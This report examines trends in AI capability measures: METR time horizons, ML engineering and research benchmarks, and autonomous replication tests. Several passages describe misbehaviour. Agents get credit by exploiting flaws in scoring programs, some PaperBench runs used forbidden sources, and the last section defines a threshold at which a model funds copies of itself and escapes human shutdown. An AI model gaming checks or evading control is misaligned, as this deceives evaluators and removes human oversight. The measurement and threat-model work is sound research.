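METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can score them. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions the agents get, and times them. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours would give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

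METR then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it on every task, and records which runs succeed. Finally, it fits a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and it falls by β every time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

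If a model has an α of 1.85 and a β of 0.46, with t in hours, its 50% horizon is about 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is about one eighth of that, or 2 hours. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, success falls to 20% on tasks about eight times as long as the 50% horizon, or about 130 hours.

The hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, though they are often mistaken for the time the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants work that does not split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

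### From minutes to more than a day

In March 2025, METR's first paper on the measure reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

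| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

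The January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Growth looks faster as a result, because the earlier models now score lower and the later one higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but considers the change worthwhile because the collection is better overall. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

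By spring 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that AI could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

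Cotra's forecasts were hard to keep up to date with the trend, and then hard to check. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that agents would finish 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. That looked much too low after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. A working week, about 40 hours, is closer to the first guess, but the second was about tasks like those in the old collection, and METR no longer had enough of those tasks to test it.

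### Does any model break the trend?

The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. That is a large change of pace, but when it happened is less clear, because the doubling time depends on the starting date as well as the tasks. The January revision gave 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024, which is faster than the roughly 110 days METR reported in November. The figures of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months cover different periods and come from different tests, so they can't be treated as successive measurements of the same pace.

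A jump in skill would put one model far above the trend line. Opus 4.6 is a good candidate, since it came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice the horizon. If Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, was exactly on trend, Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of a trend that doubles every 131 days, or about six months ahead of one that doubles every seven months. Both leads are far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for. Even the three-month lead may be noise, because the 131-day trend predicts a horizon of about 7.5 hours, which is well inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

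Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably strong arguments for more dramatic progress in 2025. Developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, and were finishing training runs much larger than GPT-4's. A horizon of eight hours by August would have been consistent with those arguments. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concludes that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

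The evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models is more mixed. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability but found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. METR's (2026) evaluation of Mythos 5.2 described it as a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of a different capability index for Anthropic's models and argued that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fits well. This is possible, but METR could publish very little of the underlying data, and a line with both a jump and a change in slope will usually fit a few points.

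The time-horizon data have the same weakness. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But a later analysis of the January data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable trends fitted about equally well and gave very different forecasts.

The evidence therefore fits an acceleration better than a threshold. Horizons grew faster, but no model is clearly far ahead of others released around the same time, and models did not become able to do a new kind of task when growth sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI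 found no comparable acceleration on a fourth measure, where models had no outside tools, but it had little earlier data for comparison.

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and could no longer grow so much faster than the rest. In November 2026, METR's figure was still about tenfold a year.

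### How quickly one task goes from failure to success

Even when horizons grow steadily, agents go from failing to succeeding at tasks of any particular length. This report's own calculation, which is not METR's, estimates how long that change takes using only the published doubling time and the shape of the curve.

If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, as in Ord's first model, its success rate on a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours is 0.5 to the power 16/H, where H is its 50% horizon in hours. The success rate is 20% when H is 6.9 hours and 80% when H is about 50 hours. The crossing, defined as the period in which success rises from 20% to 80%, takes about 10 months, because the horizon has to grow 7.2-fold, which is 2.85 doublings at 3.6 months each.

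METR's fitted curves are shallower. If the 80% horizon is one eighth of the 50% horizon and the curve is symmetric, success reaches 20% when H is 2 hours and 80% when H is 128 hours. This rise takes six doublings, or about 22 months. With either curve, the rise takes just as long for a longer task but starts later.

| Shape of the curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Crossing time at 7 months per doubling | Crossing time at 3.6 months per doubling |
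|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 2.9 | 20 months | 10 months |
| Logistic, steeper | 1/5 | 4.6 | 33 months | 17 months |
| Logistic, shallower | 1/8 | 6 | 42 months | 22 months |

One eighth is a reasonable middle value. The published ratio was about 0.10 for Opus 4.6 and 0.18 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 ratio comes from horizons of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, which tdo (2025) copied into *tdko's Shortform* from METR's report. But the ratio depends partly on the method. The top and bottom of a two-parameter curve cannot be fitted separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the measure's limitations.

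On these figures, task success would rise steeply at a threshold, but not instantly. If a new model came out every two and a half months, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, evaluators would see about four releases during a 10-month crossing and eight or nine during a 22-month one. They would have time to notice the change if they were testing the right task. The table also shows that halving the doubling time halves the time each crossing takes, so an acceleration matters even if it is not itself a threshold.

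AI may go from failing a particular task to completing it reliably much faster than this, because the curve averages success over many tasks of the same length, some easy for AI and some hard. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. 83% of model-task pairs gave the same result on every run, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on task length and the runs were independent.

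So the 22 months measure how the odds of success change for a task of unknown difficulty. On a particular task, models may go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within a release or two. Many small thresholds at scattered levels of skill would produce this smooth average. However, six identical results don't prove that a success rate is zero or 100%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes all six runs more than half the time.

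The 50% success threshold is also arbitrary, and one alternative gives a much faster trend. People fail at long tasks too, so another measure is the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than the people METR timed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates that this length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Much of the difference comes from how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers an agent's log odds of success by 0.5 and a person's by 0.3. Raising the agent's log odds by 0.5 at every length then doubles its 50% horizon. The same improvement raises the length at which the agent and the person are equally likely to succeed by 0.5/(0.5 − 0.3), or two and a half doublings. If the agent's log odds fell as slowly as the person's, a small further gain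 could put the agent ahead at every length.

In this way, steady progress could produce an abrupt change in how well AI competes with people. But the human line is a poor guide to where that would happen, because contractors probably failed at tasks when they didn't know the subject, and an employer would look for somebody who did.

### Few long tasks and estimated times

METR's measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, which are also the most relevant to research and replication. The January collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks still helped lower the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

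Adding more long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The November collection includes longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates.

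With so few hard tasks left, small decisions in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The estimates also depend on the scaffold, the software that runs the agent. When METR moved the same tasks to a new scaffold, GPT-4o's estimate fell from 9 minutes to 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, although most such changes could have been due to chance.

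In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* reworked the data to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks whose times METR had estimated. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the error would shift the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by only a little over four months.

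A constant error raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length can change it. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error because only METR has the necessary data. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish sooner than a typical professional would. Suppose horizons seemed to rise from 1 hour to 16, but the 16-hour tasks would take a typical professional 32 hours. Then the models made five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time is a fifth shorter than the measured one.

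METR thinks its human times are probably longer than experienced employees would need. Contractors start each task without an employee's background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Cheating, tidy tasks and an uneven scale

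An agent can get credit without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. The January revision also repaired or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success. If newer models cheat more skilfully, missed cheating would raise the end of the trend more than the beginning.

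A larger objection is that tasks with automatic scoring are tidier than most work. METR agrees, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI contributions that passed the tests. AI also looks weaker on METR's new tasks that require judgement than on its checkable ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates far shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

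METR's main reply to the charge of narrowness is that other fields show similar trends. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to fields such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. The horizons varied greatly between fields and any one result was noisy, but the results together suggested similar exponential growth.

The critic behind Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued in a comment there that the other tests share METR's flaws: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, the tests' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessed human times alone still seem unlikely to produce growth over successive models, since the same guesses apply to every model. Training for the tests is more worrying because it can raise scores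 from one model to the next without improving other work as much.

Even with perfect timings, a doubling in task length might not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then comparing that difficulty with the time humans take. Difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

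This partly answers Lewis's objection that benchmarks have no even scale. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score based mainly on how it does across all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis, so the near-straight trend does not depend on measuring in human hours. The scores still depend on METR's choice of tasks and on a statistical assumption about what counts as an equal step in ability.

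The difficulty of longer tasks is harder to predict. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising evenly beyond that. If month-long projects are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons will rise sharply while ability improves at its usual rate. If month-long projects require something that shorter tasks don't, such as choosing which problem to work on, horizons could stall.

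## Benchmarks of machine-learning engineering and research, 2023 to 2026

On METR's scale, an hour of debugging counts the same as an hour of choosing a research question. Machine-learning researchers get code to run, tune models to predict well, make training faster, repeat other people's experiments, invent methods and decide what to study. Since 2023, separate benchmarks have appeared for most of these kinds of work. Taken roughly in that order, from narrowest to broadest, they give a fair picture of how much of this work AI could do competently by each date.

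### Running experiments

*MLAgentBench*, one of the earliest tests, first appeared in October 2023. Its 13 tasks range from improving an image classifier on a standard set of small images to BabyLM, a research challenge in training language models on little text. Agents can read and write files, run code and look at the results. In a later version, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) found that the best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 37.5% of the time on average.

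Success rates behind that average ranged from 100% on well-known older datasets to 0% on recent competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. On the older tasks, the agents may have been recalling answers more than experimenting, because solutions to those tasks are all over the internet, while the recent competitions may have begun after the underlying models finished training. The newer tasks may also be harder, and 13 tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

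### Winning medals

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 Kaggle competitions, selected from 5,673 that had finished. In each, an agent gets the data and a description of the problem, and has 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. Its result is compared with those of the human entrants using Kaggle's rankings. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% if at least 1,000 teams entered, or in the top 40% if fewer than 250 did.

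In October 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions, including gold in 9.4%. It submitted a valid file in 82.8% of competitions and beat the median human entry in 29.4%. Agents did well when a familiar approach was enough, but they struggled to debug problems and recover from mistakes.

The scaffold affected results even more than the model did. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7% of competitions, depending on the scaffold. It scored lowest in the one Huang and colleagues had written for MLAgentBench and highest in AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle competitions. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out, while agents in the other two scaffolds sometimes stopped within minutes.

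Separate attempts also helped more than extra time. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24, but it reached 17.0% with six separate attempts of 24 hours each.

By August 2026, the agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, counting the best of three runs. Chan and colleagues counted only nine people who had ever won medals in that many Kaggle competitions, and those people had needed years. The agent had a medal within four hours in 35 of the competitions. The 72% is not directly comparable with the original 16.9%, which is an average over single runs. But even with eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview had reached only 34.1%, less than half ScienceFlow's rate.

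### What the medals leave out

A medal is an all-or-nothing score, so it can misrepresent progress as exact match does for addition. *MLE-World* (2026) gives an example from October 2026, with 51 runs for each version of an agent. One version won six gold medals and another won three, but the second submitted a valid solution in 96.1% of its runs, against 78.4% for the first, and its average position on the human leaderboard was 10.4 percentile points higher. A single competition accounted for 17 of the 31 golds that all the versions won. Nine competitions never produced a medal of any kind, so an agent could have improved a great deal on those nine without changing its medal count.

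Small samples also make scores harder to compare. In June 2026, the agent in *EurekAgent* (2026) won medals in six of seven competitions (85.71%). It entered each competition only once, and all seven came from the easiest of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, so the score does not establish a large advance over earlier agents.

Later scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. In *MLExpert* (2026), the small model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of runs on the 22 easiest competitions with one scaffold and 36.4% with another. The leader on Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* in early 2026 was an ensemble of several models. Medal rates may therefore rise with little improvement in the models themselves.

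Before testing the agent in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), its developers had it practice on 407 other Kaggle competitions. The developers of MLExpert trained their model on similar tasks. Both groups removed the competitions that appear in the benchmark, and a serious human competitor would prepare similarly, so this preparation is fair. But it makes a medal weaker evidence that the agent could do other kinds of research.

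The influence of public solutions is harder to rule out. Chan and colleagues used plagiarism-detection software to disqualify any code that was more than 60% similar to a leading public solution, but an agent that remembered the winning idea and wrote new code for it would still pass. Agents also had newer technology than many of the people on the leaderboards, so some could outrank those people without being better engineers.

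None of this comes close to explaining the rise from medals in about a third of competitions with eight attempts to medals in nearly three quarters with three. But it does make the shape of the rise unreliable. The medal count would climb steeply if many competitions had cut-offs at about the same level of skill.

### The RE-Bench crossover

A Kaggle competitor needs to produce one accurate model, while research engineers work on more open-ended problems, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does. In November 2024 METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven such problems. Each comes with a working but mediocre solution and a numerical score for improving it. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, several researcher-years went into the human attempts for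 RE-Bench and one other METR collection, and the set is still incomplete.

When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

Agents probably led early because they write code quickly and already know the standard tricks. An expert may spend the first hour or two reading the code, but then understands the problem better and keeps finding improvements. The MLE-bench result fits this explanation, since GPT-4o gained less from a long run than from starting again several times, while an agent that builds on what it has learned should benefit from a longer run.

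An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a crossover like this can move. Suppose an agent scores 0.4 after two hours and gains 0.10 with each doubling of its time. An expert scores 0.1 after two hours but gains 0.25 per doubling. Their scores are equal after two doublings, at eight hours. Now suppose each new model gains a little more per doubling, while everything else stays the same.

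| Agent's gain per doubling of time | Expert overtakes the agent after |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 hours |
| 0.15 | 16 hours |
| 0.20 | 128 hours |
| 0.25 | never |

Although the improvements are all the same size, the first moves the crossover by eight hours, the second by more than four days, and the third removes it. So agents could go from losing most long contests to winning nearly all of them within a few model releases. In practice the change would be more gradual, because the crossover would differ for each problem and each expert.

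In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Two years earlier, an expert could expect to overtake the best agent within a working day. This change is consistent with the crossover, the point at which experts overtake agents, having moved a long way. The new result does not show where the crossover is now, because people who lose within the time METR allowed might still win with another week.

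Optimisation also suits agents particularly well because they can run the program, read the score and try again as often as they like, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The clear score also makes such problems convenient for studying people who work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from late November in which all participants had to speed up the same fine-tuning script.

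### Replicating papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. For each one, the agent has to understand the paper, write all the code from scratch, run the experiments and reproduce the published results. This takes a human expert at least several days. Agents could browse the web, but the rules barred them from using the code released with the papers.

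The researchers worked with an author of each paper to divide its replication into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Each requirement concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The score is the weighted share of requirements met. A language model grades the submissions because an expert would need tens of hours for each paper.

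The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% in April 2025. On a subset of three papers, people with PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers.

An agent could score 21.0% by writing plausible code for many experiments and finishing none of them, so the score is not the share of papers it replicated. Although Starace and colleagues point out that matching the results is enough to replicate a paper, they also gave credit for earlier stages so that scores would improve incrementally. That is a sensible design, but because of it, a smooth rise in PaperBench scores would be poor evidence against a threshold in complete replications.

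In 2025, agents struggled most with getting results out of their code. When Starace and colleagues graded only whether the code looked right, o1 scored 43.4%. This score correlated only weakly with the full score (0.48), accounting for less than a quarter of its variation. The agents' final programs could run for up to 12 hours but finished in five and a half minutes on average, which suggests that few attempted the larger experiments.

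Agents also stopped making progress early, as they had on RE-Bench. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited its agents to one hour on the code-writing version of the test because the PaperBench results had shown little improvement beyond that point.

PaperBench has its own contamination problem, which will get worse with time. Starace and colleagues caught agents using forbidden sources in 10 of 646 runs and set those scores to zero. But the original code for many of these papers has been public since 2024, and newer models may have read it during training, which a web filter can't prevent. Later tests can use new material. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) extends replication to other scientific fields.

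### Inventing methods

Someone replicating a paper knows that the method works and what the answer should be. Tests of original work remove both advantages, and AI systems' early results on them were poor.

*ML Research Benchmark* (2024) tested two agents, one based on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on research competitions. Both could follow complicated instructions and produce a basic working model for every task, but neither did any non-trivial research. On BabyLM, which was also in MLAgentBench, both mostly used GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and scored about 0.53 on a grammar test where guessing gives 0.5. Several times, an agent chose a model that could not finish training within 24 hours, sometimes without saving any intermediate versions.

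*MLRC-Bench* (April 2025) measured an agent's improvement over a supplied baseline method as a percentage of the improvement achieved by a human solution. The best agent, which used an experimental version of Google's Gemini, averaged 9.3% over seven research competitions.

A single competition can distort even that average. GPT-4o, in the same scaffold, averaged 5.4%. It scored 47.5% in one competition, where the problem happened to suit a familiar technique, and made the baseline worse in two others. Without its best competition, its average would have been −1.6%.

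The experiment's most informative result was that giving agents ideas, whether from people or from another AI system, did not reliably improve their results. A shortage of good ideas was therefore probably not the agents' main limitation. Because they could not make good use of the ideas they had, the test could reveal very little about how well they would choose ideas, as you would expect when a job needs several abilities at once.

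*MLR-Bench* (May 2025) gives agents open-ended research tasks. Its instructions require agents to use real experimental results and prohibit generating fake data. They also require studies of large language models to use actual large language models, not much simpler networks.

All of these scores come from models about two years old, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. AI systems have since produced new results in mathematics, but a computer cannot check whether a machine-learning idea was worth pursuing the way it can check a proof. Newer benchmarks are becoming less artificial. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems, and *ARE-bench* (2026) uses the sessions and workspaces of real researchers.

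### Work without an answer key

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

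Skill in philosophy is relevant to machine learning because a research leader constantly has to judge whether the argument for an experiment holds up, often months before there are any data. Designing an evaluation is even closer to a research leader's work, since it involves working out what is worth measuring and how a result could mislead.

In METR's terms, models' designs on this task have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A design can clear the bar and still be of no use, perhaps because a borderline design needs so much repair that a researcher would rather start again.

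The grades improved clearly within a year while the number of designs METR would use stayed at zero, much as partial-credit scores in arithmetic can rise before exact-match scores do. If the grades keep rising, the first useful designs will look sudden to anyone who has counted only useful designs.

This is weak evidence for a trend. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, as Faisal notes, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The graders are also a small group of METR staff, who are about as well qualified to judge evaluations as anyone but might have no use for one that would suit somebody else.

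### How competence spread

Placed side by side, the results look like this.

| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Valid MLE-bench entry in 82.8% of runs (October) | – | Valid entry in 96.1% of runs on a smaller set (October) |
| Tuning models | Medal in 16.9% of competitions, single runs (October) | – | Medal in 72%, best of three runs (August) |
| Optimising programs | Ahead of experts at 2 hours, behind at 32 (November) | – | Usually matches or beats the people tested (November) |
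| Replicating papers | – | 21.0% of weighted requirements (April) | – |
| Inventing methods | Basic models only (October) | 9.3% of the human improvement (April) | – |
| Choosing what to study | – | Evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" (late in the year) | "Borderline above the bar", none useful (November) |

Agents became competent at these kinds of work in roughly the order of the rows, but the stages overlapped. In October 2024 the same agent submitted valid entries most of the time, beat the median competitor in under a third of competitions and won gold in about a tenth, so its success rate fell gradually as the standard rose. Six months later, agents met some of the requirements for replicating papers but still achieved almost nothing with new methods.

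No row of the table has more than two comparable results, which is too few to distinguish a steady climb from a sudden jump. The percentages also measure different things, so 21.0% being larger than 9.3% does not by itself show that replication is easier than invention.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides a longer series, covering more than 30 models and typically repeating each task ten times per model. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. That is a fast increase for about a year and a half, though many models were released in that time. The institute also found that performance rose on simplified versions of AI research tasks.

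So the evidence favours a gradual spread of ability across tasks, at least for work that can be scored. It is much weaker on whether agents improved gradually at each task, because nearly every figure here is an average over tasks. METR's repeated runs suggest that a model usually either can or cannot do a given task, and an average over 75 competitions would not show this.

### Is judgement a separate ability?

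Current models can outperform most skilled engineers at speeding up programs, but they have not managed to suggest an evaluation worth running. A human engineer that good at optimisation would normally be able to suggest at least one. This is some evidence that judgement is a separate ability, which might stay weak while everything else improves.

But judgement is probably not a single ability either. Two results from April 2025 differ on how well AI models judge research. The language model that marked PaperBench submissions agreed fairly well with human experts, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But a presentation of *MLRC-Bench* shows that AI judges' ratings were only weakly related to how well the agents' methods performed. The PaperBench marker had a detailed list of requirements, each small enough for a person to check within 15 minutes. The benchmark's designers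 had already made most of the difficult judgements when they wrote the list, and models of that period were much better at applying a standard than at coming up with one.

Training offers a simpler explanation for the gap. Developers can train a model extensively on Kaggle competitions because a program scores each attempt in seconds. No program can score the choice of a research direction that way, so the acceleration that Epoch AI measured in programming and mathematics may not extend to it. Naam points out that automatic scoring also biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Because training and benchmarks both favour work that is easy to score, results on most benchmarks will make AI look closer to doing all of a researcher's job than it is.

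If training is the explanation, judgement is improving on its own, slower trend, which could speed up if developers find an easy way to reward good judgement, as they did for good code. Earlier scores would be little help in predicting this. One approach is to turn parts of judgement into predictions. MLE-World, for instance, uses a model that predicts how machine-learning experiments will turn out, and anyone can check such a prediction by running the experiment. Training on such predictions could teach a model which of two experiments will give the better score. It would help less in deciding whether that score is worth improving, because the answer may take years to emerge and experts may still disagree about it then.

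A better test would give several generations of models the same set of judgement tasks, with graded marks and many more tasks than METR has now. If grades on those tasks rise whenever scores on checkable work rise, judgement is only lagging behind. If they stay flat while optimisation keeps improving, agents will become extremely good research assistants long before they can replace researchers.

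## Tests of autonomous replication

Replication should be one of the easier abilities to test, because anyone can check whether a copy of a program is running on a second machine, while even experts may disagree about whether a research question was worth asking. But the larger concern is copies that cover their own costs and survive while defenders try to delete them, and nobody can fully test that without releasing an agent outside a controlled environment.

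### A threshold in words

In 2023, researchers at ARC Evals, which later became METR, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a danger threshold. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its strategy when one fails. The system does not have to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer, because somebody else may leak or steal them first.

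A researcher at the organisation tried to define the threshold in an informal draft. The researcher imagined a system in an unmonitored data centre with its own weights, an internet connection and some money. It crosses the threshold if it can fund and create copies of itself and become "plausibly resilient" to people who want to shut it down. The researcher admitted that this definition lacks legibility and reproducibility. Two evaluators could watch the same agent and disagree about whether it was plausibly resilient.

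The proposed remedy was a list of concrete tasks that any system past the threshold should be able to do. A system that fails them is probably below the threshold, but one that passes may still be far below it. Most later tests have the same limitation, so they are more useful for showing that weak models are probably below the threshold than for determining whether strong models have passed it.

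*RepliBench*, an April 2025 benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four parts. An agent must obtain model weights, obtain resources such as money and computing power, get copies running on new machines, and persist by keeping its access to those machines and staying out of human control.

### Four easy tasks in 2023

Kinniment, Sato and their co-authors built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 runs. All nine successes were on four tasks: finding a password in a set of files, making a phone call, looking up a fact on Wikipedia and listing BBC headlines. None managed to install a small open model on a rented server, a much easier task for an agent than keeping itself running without human help.

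Many failures were elementary. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck in a loop looking for the wallet's credentials. Another tried to set its own software to restart after a crash, but issued a command that would have shut that software down if it had been running on the same machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, because the agents had failed at tasks much easier than replication. They declined to say the same of the next generation of models. They knew of no evidence that scores on such tests rise smoothly as models grow, and they expected better scaffolds and further training to improve performance. They had also chosen tasks with different obstacles so that progress on one ability would not cause a jump in the overall score. This makes the test a better gauge, but a smooth rise in its score would be partly due to its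 design.

In the pilot, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more of the tasks than a pre-release version. OpenAI had trained the released version further to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate, so the pilot also gives a small hint that training can improve abilities nobody is selecting for.

### RepliBench and its ten attempts

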